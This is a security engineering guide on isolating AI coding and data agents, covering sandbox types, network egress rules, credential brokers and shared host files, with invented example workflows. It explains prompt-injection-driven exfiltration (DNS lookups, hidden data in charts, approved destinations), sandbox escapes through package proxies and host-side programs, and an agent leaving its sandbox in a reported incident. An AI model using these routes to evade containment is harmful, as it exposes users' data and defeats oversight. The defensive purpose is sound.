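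Memory determines how many sandboxes fit on a server. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, so 512 of them needed about 100 GB, or 5% of the server's memory. A microVM also needs memory for its own kernel. *Nanvix* (2026), which introduces a minimal virtual machine system, reports that a tiny web program used roughly ten times as much memory in a Linux microVM as in Nanvix. The ratio would be smaller for a script that loads pandas, because the library itself uses so much memory.

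Agents' memory use also changes during a session. *ParaCell* (2026) sampled it once a second while Claude Code worked on programming tasks and found sharp rises and falls. Containers inside virtual machines are hard to resize quickly enough to match these changes without leaving memory unused. *TideSand* (2026) shows two tasks in which processor use came in bursts but the memory stayed occupied between them. A firm that keeps sandboxes open should therefore measure the peaks and the idle periods before it buys servers.

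The boundary can also slow down code that is already running. *Nanvix* timed a small web request and reply a million times. The median time was 121 microseconds for an ordinary process, 240 in Firecracker and 387 in gVisor. The extra quarter of a millisecond in gVisor is irrelevant when code draws one chart, but it could matter to a program that makes thousands of small requests. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) found that the web server Nginx generally handled fewer requests in Kata than in an ordinary container. Neither test resembles an agent compiling a project, so the example firm should time its own build in each candidate.

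Compatibility may rule out an option before speed does. Python code needs a special build of Python called Pyodide to run in WebAssembly, and some languages don't compile to it at all. gVisor can cause problems for build tools that rely on unusual system calls. MicroVMs need hardware virtualisation, which some rented cloud machines don't offer. Firecracker's original design didn't support graphics processors, so a team whose agents train models should check for current support or consider a service such as Modal.

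### One sandbox per command or per session

An agent may run hundreds of commands in one session. The total start-up time is the number of sandboxes multiplied by the time each takes to start.

| Arrangement for a session of 200 commands | Calculation | Total start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| A new microVM for each command | 200 × 125 ms | 25 seconds |
| New process restrictions for each command | 200 × 5 ms | 1 second |
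| A new container for each command, restored from a snapshot with a library loaded | 200 × 0.29 to 0.42 seconds | 58 to 84 seconds |
| One microVM for the whole session | 1 × 125 ms | 0.125 seconds |

If the model takes five seconds to write each command (an invented figure), the session spends 1,000 seconds on writing commands alone. Using 200 microVMs adds 2.5% to that, so the delay is tolerable for many agents, particularly those that run unattended.

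Packages are a bigger obstacle. An agent that installs a library in one command usually relies on it in the next, but a new sandbox contains only what is in its image or snapshot. Sivaraman and colleagues studied 6,833 recorded sessions and found that in 30.8% of them, the agent imported new packages after the first turn. The firm therefore cannot reliably use the agent's first command to decide which packages to include in an image.

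One sandbox per session avoids this problem but removes the isolation between commands. Suppose command 12 installs a malicious package that replaces `git` and leaves a process running in the background. When command 150 later opens a confidential file, the background process can read it. The fake `git` also runs whenever the agent saves its work. With a new sandbox for each command, the process and the fake `git` would have disappeared after command 12.

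Malicious code could still survive a change of sandbox by hiding in a test or a build script. Command 13 normally needs the project files that command 12 wrote, so the firm has to carry the project folder into the new sandbox. Changing sandboxes helps most when the firm carries over only a few files of a known type.

A sensible compromise is to keep one sandbox for a stretch of work and replace it when the level of trust changes. In the example, the agent would install and test packages in the first sandbox, then handle the confidential file in a new one without those packages. Snapshots could make this faster. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the DeltaBox system can save a sandbox or return it to an earlier state in under 10 milliseconds by storing only what changed. Returning to an earlier state removes later changes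 inside the sandbox, but it cannot recall data the code has already sent elsewhere.

Different users should never share a session. If one user's code leaves a file behind, it could expose that user's data to the next user or alter the next user's results.

### When a hardened container is enough

A hardened container runs without administrator rights or extra privileges, and has read-only system files, a system call filter and resource limits. Docker containers are the most common code sandbox for agents, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, and most engineering teams already know how to run them.

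Many of the dangers come from a model's mistakes, such as a script that deletes the wrong folder, fills the disk or starts processes in an endless loop. A hardened container limits all of these without a separate kernel. Unless somebody has configured the container badly, even a hostile script can escape only through a kernel bug that works on the firm's patched host. If that host holds only the current job, an escape would gain the attacker little, and money and effort might do more good elsewhere, for example in removing a password from the container.

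The argument for a separate kernel starts from the fact that containers share a large one. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, points out that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape and recommends gVisor or Kata for all generated code. Docker argues that containers suit code a firm trusts and microVMs suit code it doesn't fully trust. Docker benefits from this argument because it sells a microVM product, but Wang and Zheng, who develop a lighter alternative, reach a similar conclusion about hostile customers.

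Isolation can fail even when the sandbox has its own kernel. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines through configuration mistakes as well as software bugs. A microVM gives an attacker fewer routes to the host than a container does, but the firm still has to patch it and restrict what the code can reach.

The choice depends mainly on whether an outsider can influence the code and whether the host holds anything beyond the current job. If both are true, the firm should use a separate kernel. gVisor is a reasonable second choice where hardware virtualisation is unavailable. If either is false, a hardened container is usually enough. The firm can make the second condition false by giving each job its own disposable virtual machine, because code that escapes the container then reaches only a machine that the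 firm is about to delete.

### Build pipelines

Workflow B meets both conditions. Its build server also persists between jobs, so malicious code could wait for a later build.

The firm should start a new virtual machine for each repair job and delete it afterwards, even if the job fails. The controlling program holds the key for the model service, so it should stay outside this machine. It copies the repository into the machine, runs the test command there and collects the patch as plain text. If the build server is a rented virtual machine that cannot start others, the firm can request a separate machine from its cloud provider for each job or run the tests in gVisor.

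A shared package cache would weaken this arrangement. If jobs can write to the cache, one job can alter a package that the next job reads on another disposable machine. The firm can give jobs read-only access and let only a separate process that runs no generated code write to the cache.

### Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and a setting called RuntimeClass determines which software starts a pod's containers. An engineer can switch a pod from ordinary containers to gVisor or Kata with one line in its specification, once an administrator has installed the software on the servers. Without that line, Kubernetes uses the default, which is normally an ordinary container, so the cluster should reject any pod for generated code that doesn't name the required RuntimeClass.

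Agent Sandbox, a project of a Kubernetes special interest group, adds a `Sandbox` object to Kubernetes. A team can define a template, request a sandbox from it and keep a pool of sandboxes already running to reduce the wait at the start of a session. When a session ends, the firm should delete the sandbox rather than return it to the pool.

Podala Narasimha uses this project in a reference architecture that assumes an attacker has full control of the agent. It places agents, tool servers, generated code and a central gateway in separate areas of the cluster. An agent cannot create pods or call the Kubernetes administration interface. It sends a message through the gateway to a tool server, which requests a `Sandbox` on its behalf. Kubernetes then checks any change to the cluster a second time and can, for example, reject an attempt to shut down a production service even if the gateway approved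 it by mistake.

The example sandbox in this architecture uses gVisor and runs the code without administrator rights. Its system files are read-only, and it has no token for the Kubernetes API. The specification identifies the container image by its hash, so nobody can substitute another image under the same name. Each sandbox gets at most one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage. The specification sets neither an expiry time nor a limit on the number of processes, so a firm that copies it should add both.

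Cloud providers differ in how much of the isolation software they manage for customers. Google's Kubernetes service offers a managed version of Agent Sandbox with gVisor and pools that supply a sandbox in under a second. Microsoft's service offers managed Kata virtual machines on servers that run Azure Linux. Amazon's service had no managed sandbox software in late 2026, so its customers had to install and patch gVisor or Kata themselves.

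Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attacks or overhead, so the architecture is a well-argued plan that the firm would have to test on its own cluster.

### Hosted sandboxes

With a hosted service such as E2B, a program sends code over the internet and receives the output. The provider starts the microVMs, separates customers from one another and patches the kernels and servers. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for OpenAI's Codex in the cloud, where each task gets its own sandbox with network restrictions, resource limits and its own copy of the files.

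Outsourcing the servers still leaves the customer with several duties:

- It decides which files and credentials enter each sandbox, and which addresses the code may contact.
- It chooses the image and updates the packages in it.
- It gives each of its own customers a separate sandbox. The provider sees only one account and cannot tell whose spreadsheet is whose.
- It sets time and spending limits, deletes finished sandboxes and checks how long the provider keeps snapshots.
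- It protects the key that starts sandboxes, because anyone who has it could run code at the firm's expense or perhaps open existing sandboxes.
- It treats the output as untrusted. A result file that a microVM produced can still contain a hostile formula or script.

The contract should specify how quickly the provider patches a known sandbox escape, where it stores data and when it reports an incident. The firm should also ask whether the service uses microVMs, gVisor or ordinary containers, since providers sell all of these as sandboxes.

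### The boundary for each workflow

Both conditions favour a separate kernel for workflow A, but moving every developer to a microVM will take time. In the meantime, the firm can turn on the coding products' own sandboxes, which mostly restrict processes. After the move, it can keep using them for work that a Linux microVM cannot do.

Workflow C needs a microVM because strangers' files influence code that runs near other customers' data. The sandbox should last for one request, including the retry when a script uses the wrong column name. Workflow E can use hardened containers as long as only staff requests and reviewed packages reach it. But the firm should install gVisor on the cluster now, so that engineers can change the RuntimeClass before they connect an outside source.

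The firm can set its first resource limits somewhat above the peak usage it measures in ordinary jobs. Limits on memory and processes prevent one job from disrupting the others, and a time limit stops a job that would otherwise run indefinitely. The limits and lifetimes in the table are invented.

| Workflow | Boundary | Resource limits (invented) | Lifetime (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Coding agents on laptops | A local microVM; the product's own sandbox during the transition and for native Mac work | 4 cores, 8 GB of memory, 20 GB of disk, 500 processes | One session on one repository, at most 8 hours |
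| B. Test repair in the build pipeline | A disposable virtual machine for the test command, with the controlling program outside | 4 cores, 8 GB of memory, 20 GB of disk, 500 processes | One repair job, at most 30 minutes |
| C. Python on customer files | A microVM | 1 core, 1 GB of memory, 512 MB of disk, 50 processes | One customer request, at most 2 minutes |
| D. No-code and sales agents | The vendor's boundary, which the vendor must describe in writing; otherwise the firm disables code steps | The vendor's limits, plus 100 actions per run where the product allows a cap | One run, with the vendor's confirmation that no files or processes remain |
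| E. Agent service on Kubernetes | A hardened container; gVisor or Kata before any outside text reaches the agent | 1 core, 1 GB of memory, 512 MB of disk, 100 processes | One user's session, at most 1 hour |

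## Limiting network access and credentials

A microVM around the chart script in workflow C stops it from reaching the application server's files, but doesn't limit where the script can send `orders.csv`. If the sandbox has an open internet connection, an injected instruction can make the script upload the spreadsheet to a stranger's server without escaping the sandbox. Code can also do harm through a credential. In workflow B, a test that finds a cloud password on the build server could use it to delete a database on another machine. Tuttle (2026) writes in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that isolation alone "contains the process, not its consequences". Tuttle was writing for Vercel, which sells sandboxes with a firewall, but the point applies to any sandbox product.

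Egress control restricts which outside destinations a sandbox may contact, which limits where data can go. Limiting credentials reduces what the code can do at the destinations it reaches.

### Starting with no network

The firm should first block all network access, then allow only the destinations that a workflow needs. Some products do the opposite by default. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* lists unrestricted internet access as the default policy, and Docker says that Docker Desktop's sandboxes permit access to everything except private networks and the host by default.

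Suppose the engineers for workflow C ask for three things:

- **Python packages.** The engineers can build these into the sandbox's image, so the script doesn't need a package registry.
- **Exchange rates.** The application server can download a small table every morning and copy it into each sandbox.
- **The customer's past orders.** These run to several gigabytes, and the script doesn't know which months it needs until it has read the spreadsheet. The engineers therefore add one destination, the firm's internal order service.

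Some jobs need access to a network destination only part of the time. Vercel lets customers change the network rules while a sandbox is running, so a job can install packages with the network open, then close it before untrusted code starts. Confidential files should enter the sandbox only after the network has closed. Having a program on the host collect the results is safer than reopening the network to send them, because a malicious package could have left a process running that would then have network access too.

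### What each layer can verify

| Layer | What it can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Name resolution | The site name that the code looks up | Whether the code connects to an address it already knows |
| Address | The destination's numerical address and port | Which of the sites at that address gets the request |
| Encrypted connection | The site name that the code announces when it connects | The site, path and data named inside the encryption |
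| Proxy that decrypts | The site, method, path and headers of each request | What the destination does with the request |
| Request content | Size, format and recognisable patterns | Whether permitted data contains something hidden |

**Name resolution.** Before a program contacts a site by name, it normally asks a resolver for the site's address. A filter can refuse lookups for names that aren't on a list. But the lookup itself can carry data, because code can put part of a file into the name and the resolver may pass it on to whoever runs the domain. BeyondTrust, a security company, found that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a hosted service for running agents' code, permitted such lookups in its sandbox mode despite a "no network access" configuration (The Hacker News, *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration*, 2026). Amazon considers this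 intended behaviour and recommends filtering lookups and using the service's VPC mode, which uses a private network that the customer controls.

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of that product's vulnerabilities, describes a similar gap. Docker's rules covered web traffic but not lookups. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) gives 0.33.0 as the repaired version.

A firewall can check each connection's address and port against a list. This works for every kind of traffic and suits internal servers whose addresses rarely change. The firm should block its private address ranges except where a workflow needs them. It should also block the cloud provider's metadata address, where a program may be able to obtain the server's credentials. Address rules are less suitable for public sites, which often share or change addresses.

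Broad address rules can also let code bypass stricter ones. In Vercel's firewall, code that connects directly to an address in a permitted range avoids the checks on site names. If a policy permits address ranges but no site names, the code can look up any site name.

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS. When a program opens a TLS connection, it normally sends the site's name unencrypted in a field called SNI. Vercel's firewall checks this name and usually forwards the connection without decrypting it, which also works for encrypted connections to Postgres databases. However, the encrypted request can name a different site. If both sites share servers that accept the mismatch, the request reaches a site the firm never approved. Vercel documents this weakness and advises customers to permit specific hostnames whose servers host nothing else.

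A firm can use a proxy to permit GET requests, which normally read data, and refuse POST requests, which normally send it. To read an encrypted request, the proxy ends the sandbox's encrypted connection on the host, then opens a new one to the destination. The sandbox has to trust a certificate authority that the proxy controls, and Vercel and Cloudflare (2026) both create a separate one for each sandbox.

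Firewall rules that add keys to requests are easy to get wrong. In Vercel's firewall, if a rule adds a key to only certain requests to a site, other requests to that site still go through without the key unless the administrator adds a final rule that rejects them.

**Request content.** The proxy can also examine the data in a request. It may detect a bank account number in plain text, but probably not one that the code has encrypted or hidden in the pixels of an image. Limits on the size and number of requests are cruder but harder to evade, because they apply whatever the data contains.

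### How approved destinations can carry data out

Checks on a site's name and address don't identify the account that receives the data. Suppose the firm permits a public code-hosting site so that workflow B can download source code. An attacker can open an account on the same site, and malicious code in the sandbox can upload the firm's source code to that account. The checks would allow the upload because the site is approved.

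A proxy can refuse uploads or allow them only to the firm's own repository. It should also remove any credential that the code supplies. Because of a flaw that stack.watch dates to October, Docker's proxy could leave the code's credential in a request when it added the user's. Some services might then have accepted the request under an attacker's account.

Sandboxed code can leak data through an internal package registry, even though the firm runs it. Many registries fetch missing packages from the internet on request, so the code can send data out of the firm by putting it in the name of a package it requests. If the sandbox's account can publish packages, the code can also store a confidential file in the registry for someone else to collect.

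The registry may also have security flaws. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent in July's Hugging Face incident left its sandbox through a package proxy, the only service it was allowed to contact. GitLab concludes that a workload that can take over a permitted destination can reach whatever that destination can reach. The firm should therefore fill a read-only registry with reviewed packages in advance and block the registry's internet access while untrusted code can contact it.

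### The Vercel Sandbox filtering flaw

On 12 October 2026, AIR, an AI security startup, reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that also involved an approved server. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, traces it to how servers handle digital certificates. Code in the sandbox could present a specially made certificate to an approved server, which would then contact the attacker's server.

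The code could therefore leak data without connecting to a forbidden destination, and the firewall detected only permitted traffic. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

No fix existed at the time of publication. AIR's co-founder told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it was unclear how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley, so this account of its position comes from AIR.

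Until a fix is available, Vercel's customers can use its `deny-all` policy for sandboxes that hold confidential data. Rules that make the firewall decrypt a connection may also help, because the firewall then makes its own connection to the approved server, and the sandbox's certificate should not reach that server. This is an inference from Vercel's description of its firewall, so customers should test it before relying on it.

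### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Any program that can read a key in a file or environment variable can copy it, and the copy may work long after the sandbox is deleted. A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that adds a secret to approved requests, so the code in the sandbox never holds it.

In workflow C, the script requests last year's orders from the order service without supplying a key. The proxy checks the request's destination, method and path. If the request is allowed, the broker adds the key and sends the request over a new encrypted connection. The script receives only the orders. Cloudflare's broker can use a different key for each sandbox. When an administrator replaces a key, the next request uses the new one.

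The code can still use the key while it runs, because the broker adds the key to every request that the rules permit, including malicious ones. The proxy also has to check replies for secrets. In another October flaw on stack.watch's list, Docker's proxy sometimes failed to hide login tokens in a provider's reply, because one of its checks on the site's name was case-sensitive.

Secrets can also enter the sandbox with incoming requests. Daytona (2026), a sandbox provider, disclosed a flaw that exposed the credential of the account that launched a sandbox. Anyone who stole it could use all of that account's permissions, including access to the organisation's other sandboxes. Daytona's proxy now removes the credential before the request reaches the sandbox. The company deployed the fix within five hours of receiving the report.

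### CVE-2026-136998 in Docker Sandboxes

A broker must also check where it sends a key. Docker Sandboxes can use third-party kits, which supply settings for an agent. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, Docker recorded the permitted destinations for a key when a developer approved a kit. But on later runs it checked only whether the developer had approved the AI service, not whether the destination was still the same.

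A malicious update to the kit could therefore redirect the key to an attacker's server without the developer seeing a new approval request. The log would show an ordinary permitted connection, without recording that Docker had added a key. The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. PCQuest reports that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw, and that the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential. The published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

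Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. The flaw affects earlier versions back to 0.43.0. The new version enforces the approved destinations and treats an approval that lists no destinations as missing. Firms that used third-party kits should upgrade, check where the kits send credentials, and replace any keys that may have leaked. They can also include each kit's destinations in the agent's configuration record, so that any change to them shows up as drift.

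### Expiry, scope and identity

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a token, but misuse can begin within seconds of the theft. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 software images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, bots first used the AWS keys after a median of 51 seconds, and had used all of them within 15 minutes. A token that lasted two minutes would still have worked when the bots first tried most of those keys.

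Expiry would have helped more with the OpenAI keys. Bots tested them soon after publication and then mostly left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last upload, someone emptied an account by sending 143 requests with one key in less than a day. A one-hour token would have expired by then.

Limited permissions gave the clearest protection. In the second round, nobody used the restricted OpenAI or Anthropic keys to consume tokens, the units of text that the providers charge for. The leaks were public, and many bots watch for such leaks, so the timings may not apply to a credential stolen from a private sandbox. Still, a firm should limit a credential's permissions as well as its lifetime.

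A token's scope can be limited by operation, data and task. In workflow C, for example, the token should permit reading one customer's orders during one request. Vercel can forward a sandbox's request to the firm's own proxy with a signed identity token that identifies the sandbox. The proxy checks the identity token's signature, issuer, expiry and intended recipient. It then finds the customer in the firm's records and obtains a token for that customer's orders. If the proxy took the customer number from the request instead, malicious code could ask for another customer's orders.

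Each agent should also have its own identity instead of using an employee's login, so that the logs show whether the agent or the employee acted and the firm can revoke the agent's access without stopping the employee's work. In Daytona's case, misuse of a stolen credential would have looked like ordinary activity in the company's audit logs.

Outside agents and AI tools need narrow permissions too. Trend Micro describes an intrusion, disclosed in April 2026, in which attackers compromised Context.ai and used its Google Workspace tokens to enter Vercel's internal systems.

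### Removing permissions when a task no longer needs them

An agent may stop needing a permission well before its token expires. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a program that checks a coding agent's tool calls and withdraws temporary permissions.

In the paper's main example, an agent adds a timeout option to `api.py` and then has to change `serialization.py`. A written contract gives the agent access to `api.py` from the start and lets it request access to `serialization.py`.

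1. The model requests access, and PORTICO checks the request against the contract.
2. PORTICO issues handles, which are references that permit particular operations on that file for a limited period.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles and stops offering them to the model.
5. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

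Only a trusted event, such as a test that PORTICO started or a person's approval, can end or renew a permission. The model cannot extend one by writing that it needs more time. Docker's *17,600 Actions* also recommends preventing untrusted content from granting itself authority.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the file again, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. In a separate test with six attempts to write after the permission had ended, PORTICO allowed none and the other version allowed all six. These results show that withdrawal works as designed, but not how often agents misuse old permissions. The comparison version also had no way to refuse.

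The broader tests, mostly with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, also show that PORTICO can reduce task completion. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permissions. In another 17 scenarios that offered the agent forbidden resources, the fixed list allowed violations in 82% of runs and PORTICO allowed none. But the same contract both controlled PORTICO and defined a violation, so that result depends on the contract being right. On 14 tasks in real Python projects, the agent committed no violations under any arrangement, including unrestricted access.

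PORTICO controls only actions that pass through its tools. A running Python script can open files or connections without using them, so the sandbox and proxy still need their own limits. Somebody must also write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes. The effort is easier to justify for workflow C, where one contract could cover thousands of similar requests. The broker could withdraw the order-service token as soon as the application server has collected the chart.

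### A policy for workflow C

The policy below applies to one customer request. All its details are invented.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted destination | `orders.internal.example` on port 443; block all other names and addresses |
| Name resolution | Answer only for that name, from a fixed list, and forward no lookups |
| Method and path | GET requests to `/v1/orders`, with no data in the body |
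| Parameters | A start month and an end month, within the last ten years |
| Headers | The proxy discards the script's headers and writes its own |
| Outgoing volume | At most 20 requests of 1 KB each |
| Incoming volume | At most 50 MB in total |
| Credential | Held by the broker; permits reading one customer's orders |
| Expiry | When the application server collects the chart, or after 2 minutes |
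| Results | One PNG image of at most 500 KB and 10 KB of printed text, which the application server collects |
| Failure | If the proxy or broker stops working, block all traffic |

The firm ranked Workflow C assuming it had no network access, so it should rank the workflow again before enabling this policy. Under the policy, the code still has no permitted way to send data directly outside the firm.

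### What an attacker could still do

If an outsider's comment in the spreadsheet leads the model to write a malicious script, the script can do some harm even if every rule in the table works. It can read the whole spreadsheet and up to 50 MB of the same customer's past orders, including orders from months the chart doesn't use.

It can hide some of that data in the chart. A 500 KB image can hold thousands of order records, and the sales manager may send it to the person who wrote the comment. The application server can redraw the image at a lower resolution, which would destroy many hidden messages, but small text may still be readable.

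Data can also leave the sandbox through the printed text, which the controlling program sends to the model. That text could contain a new injected instruction, and if the controlling program can also send email, the model might follow the instruction and email the orders to the attacker. The network policy doesn't prevent this because the email tool runs outside the sandbox. The firm should therefore keep tools that contact outsiders away from this agent or require a person to approve each message.

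Even the choice of months can carry a little data. Ten years contain 120 months, which gives 120 × 121 / 2 = 7,260 possible date ranges. Each request can encode log₂(7,260), or about 12.8 bits, so 20 requests can encode about 32 bytes. That is enough for a password, although the attacker would need access to the order service's logs to read it.

The script can also attack the order service through the requests it is allowed to make. If the service has a flaw in how it reads dates, the attacker might gain access to other customers' orders despite the narrow token. The firm should patch the service as carefully as one that faces the internet and block the service's outgoing connections where possible.

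Finally, the script can draw a false chart, for example by leaving out a bad month. Network rules cannot detect this, so the sales manager should check the totals against the original orders before using the chart for an important decision.

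## Controlling files and services shared with the host

The chart in workflow C leaves its sandbox as an image, which the application server never runs. Workflow A is harder to isolate because the coding agent must edit the developer's project, so its sandbox usually shares the project folder with the laptop. If the agent changes a build script inside a microVM, the script can do little harm there. But when the developer presses "build" in an editor on the laptop, the same script runs with the developer's permissions and can reach login keys and the office network.

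The editor in this example is a host-side program, meaning one outside the sandbox that reads or runs files the agent can write. Version-control tools, build systems and other coding agents can also be host-side programs. Some start automatically, for instance when a developer opens a folder. The sandbox's file and network rules don't apply to host-side programs.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a July report for Pillar Security (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), shows that Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity could all affect the host from inside their sandboxes, almost always because a trusted program outside later used something the agent had written. It lists five of its seven findings as fixed. Google accepted the other two, both in Antigravity, as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit and did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped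 four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Some of the fixes arrived in Cursor 3.0.0 and Codex 0.95.0, so the example firm should treat these as minimum versions. Pillar sells a product that monitors laptops for this problem, but the vendors' fixes are good evidence that it is real.

### Mapping what the sandbox shares

The security team can map the shared files and services for each workflow in five steps.

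1. List every location the agent can write to, including temporary folders and package caches. Check the agent's file tools and its shell commands separately. The University of Vermont explains in its guidance on Claude Code that these are two routes to the same files, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other.
2. For each location, list the host-side programs that read it. Developers can name the programs they open themselves. To find those that start automatically, the team can record file access on a test laptop during an ordinary working day.
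3. Mark each program that can execute what it reads. This includes programs that read a settings file and then run a command named in it. As in the ranking of execution paths, "unknown" counts as "yes".
4. List the local services that the sandbox can contact. A local service is a program that runs in the background and accepts requests from other programs on the same machine, such as Docker or a database. Many accept requests through a Unix socket, a connection point that appears as a file, so a rule about internet addresses may not cover them.
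5. Give each row a control and somebody to maintain it. Repeat the exercise when developers adopt a new editor extension or build tool.

The table shows the result for workflow A. The answers are invented, and the controls assume that developers have moved to a local microVM.

| What the agent could write to or contact | Host-side program or local service | Can it execute content? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
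| Source code, tests and build scripts | Build tool and test runner | Yes | Build and test in the sandbox; run on the laptop only after review |
| Editor settings and tasks | The editor | Yes | Read-only for the agent |
| Git's internal folder | Git and the editor's Git features | Yes | A separate copy of the repository for the agent |
| Python environment and installed packages | The editor's Python extension | Yes | A separate environment for the laptop, outside any shared folder |
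| Agent instructions, skills, hooks and lists of MCP servers | Coding agents on the laptop | Yes | Read-only for the agent; only a person may edit them |
| Package cache | The laptop's package installer | Yes | A separate cache for the sandbox |
| Home folder, including the shell's start-up files | The developer's shell | Yes | Do not share it |
| Spreadsheets and documents | Office software | Unknown; some contain macros | Open them with macros switched off |
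| Docker on the laptop | The Docker service | Yes, with wide access to the laptop | Block the socket; run containers inside the microVM |
| A development database | The database service | Unknown | Run a copy with test data inside the microVM |

### What the controls cost developers

A read-only mount is a folder that the sandbox can read but not change. The operating system blocks writes from every command, so the agent cannot get around the rule by switching tools. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that Codex's standard profile for editing a project keeps `.git` and `.codex` read-only while the rest of the project stays writable. This protection also blocks some legitimate work. According to a Codex change note, *make .git read-only within a writable root when using Seatbelt*, `git commit` fails by default, and Codex has to ask for permission.

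NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* goes further for agents' configuration files, recommending that the product not let the user approve such a change, so that only a direct edit by a person can alter the file. A developer who wants the agent to add a hook would have to paste it in by hand, a minor inconvenience for a file that rarely changes. The bigger weakness of read-only mounts is that somebody has to know which files to protect, and a new extension may start reading a file that isn't on the list.

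The agent can work in its own clone of the repository inside the sandbox, while the developer's editor keeps the original open and only a patch comes out. Programs on the host then don't read anything the agent wrote until somebody applies the patch. A full clone is safer than a Git worktree, which shares Git's internal data with the original. However, developers can't watch changes appear in their editor, and large repositories take time and disk space to copy. A clone also lacks uncommitted work and files that Git ignores, such as local settings, so some projects won't build until somebody supplies them. The protection is lost if a developer opens the agent's clone directly on the laptop to save time.

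Someone still has to review the patch before merging it. They should do this on the code-hosting site or in a plain viewer, since opening the changed project in an editor may run code. Reviewing takes time, and developers will probably skim a patch of 2,000 lines. A program can use the mapping table to put changes to build scripts, settings and hooks at the top of the review. Files other than code need a different display. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) presents a workspace for agents that edit office documents. The workspace shows spreadsheet changes by row and cell and presentation changes by slide.

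The firm can also run the helpers inside the same sandbox as the agent. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* states that Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, so the firm has to handle hooks and local MCP servers separately. Anthropic's sandbox program can wrap MCP servers and other helpers, and Anthropic advises installing the program outside every folder that the sandbox can write to. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts, though developers would then have to set up their extensions again. Moving a helper inside the sandbox also exposes its credentials to the generated code, so a helper that holds a valuable key may be safer outside, as long as it cannot read anything the agent writes.

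Blocking the sockets of local services is the least disruptive of these controls for developers who don't use containers. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives a sandbox access to the host. Codex blocks local services by default, and OpenAI describes socket access as an escape hatch for tools such as Docker, to be used sparingly. However, blocking the sockets breaks test suites that start a database in a container. Running a second container service inside the microVM solves this, but it uses more memory and has to download its images again.

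Inconvenience affects security because developers switch off controls that get in their way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 41 of them, a sandbox had blocked legitimate work or left files inside its limits unprotected. Some products offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and the researchers found that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether. People post about failures more than about uneventful use, so the reports don't show how often this happens.

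For workflow A, I would choose the separate working copy as the main control, run containers inside the microVM, and have each patch reviewed. Some microVM products, including SideKernel, share the project folder automatically, so the firm should check that it can turn this off. Until developers have moved to microVMs, read-only configuration files and blocked sockets are the least disruptive protection.

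### The gap between checking and using

Suppose a developer reads the agent's new test script at 10:00 and approves it. A process that the agent left running changes the script at 10:01, and the developer runs it at 10:02. The developer reviewed the script carefully but ran a different version. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, published in July 2026, finds several cases in which a product checks something once and then trusts it indefinitely. A permission can remain in force after the task that needed it has ended. A user can approve a skill whose files later change, and an MCP server can alter a tool after the agent has accepted its description. Only two of the survey's 39 papers deal mainly with this problem. One tested agents on 66 tasks and found that combining three defences reduced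 the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

The survey suggests checking again immediately before use. This shortens the gap, but something could still change between the second check and the use. A stronger method is to make sure that the checked version is the one that runs, as Sandlock does for network addresses. For files, the example firm can do the following:

1. Stop the agent and every process in its sandbox.
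2. Copy the patch to a folder that the sandbox cannot write to, and calculate its hash.
3. Have the reviewer approve that hash.
4. Apply the patch only if its hash still matches. Any later change needs a new approval.

Approvals of single actions have the same weakness. NVIDIA advises products never to store them, because permission to edit a shell's start-up file once for a good reason could later let an attacker add code to it. This would produce more prompts, but Zhong and colleagues found that users' review of requests contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, including 80 in which users had let the agent proceed without asking. I think both points are right and can be reconciled by asking less often. An agent that works on a separate copy needs no approval for ordinary edits, so the firm can reserve fresh approvals for the patch and the few irreversible actions.

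### Rolling back file changes

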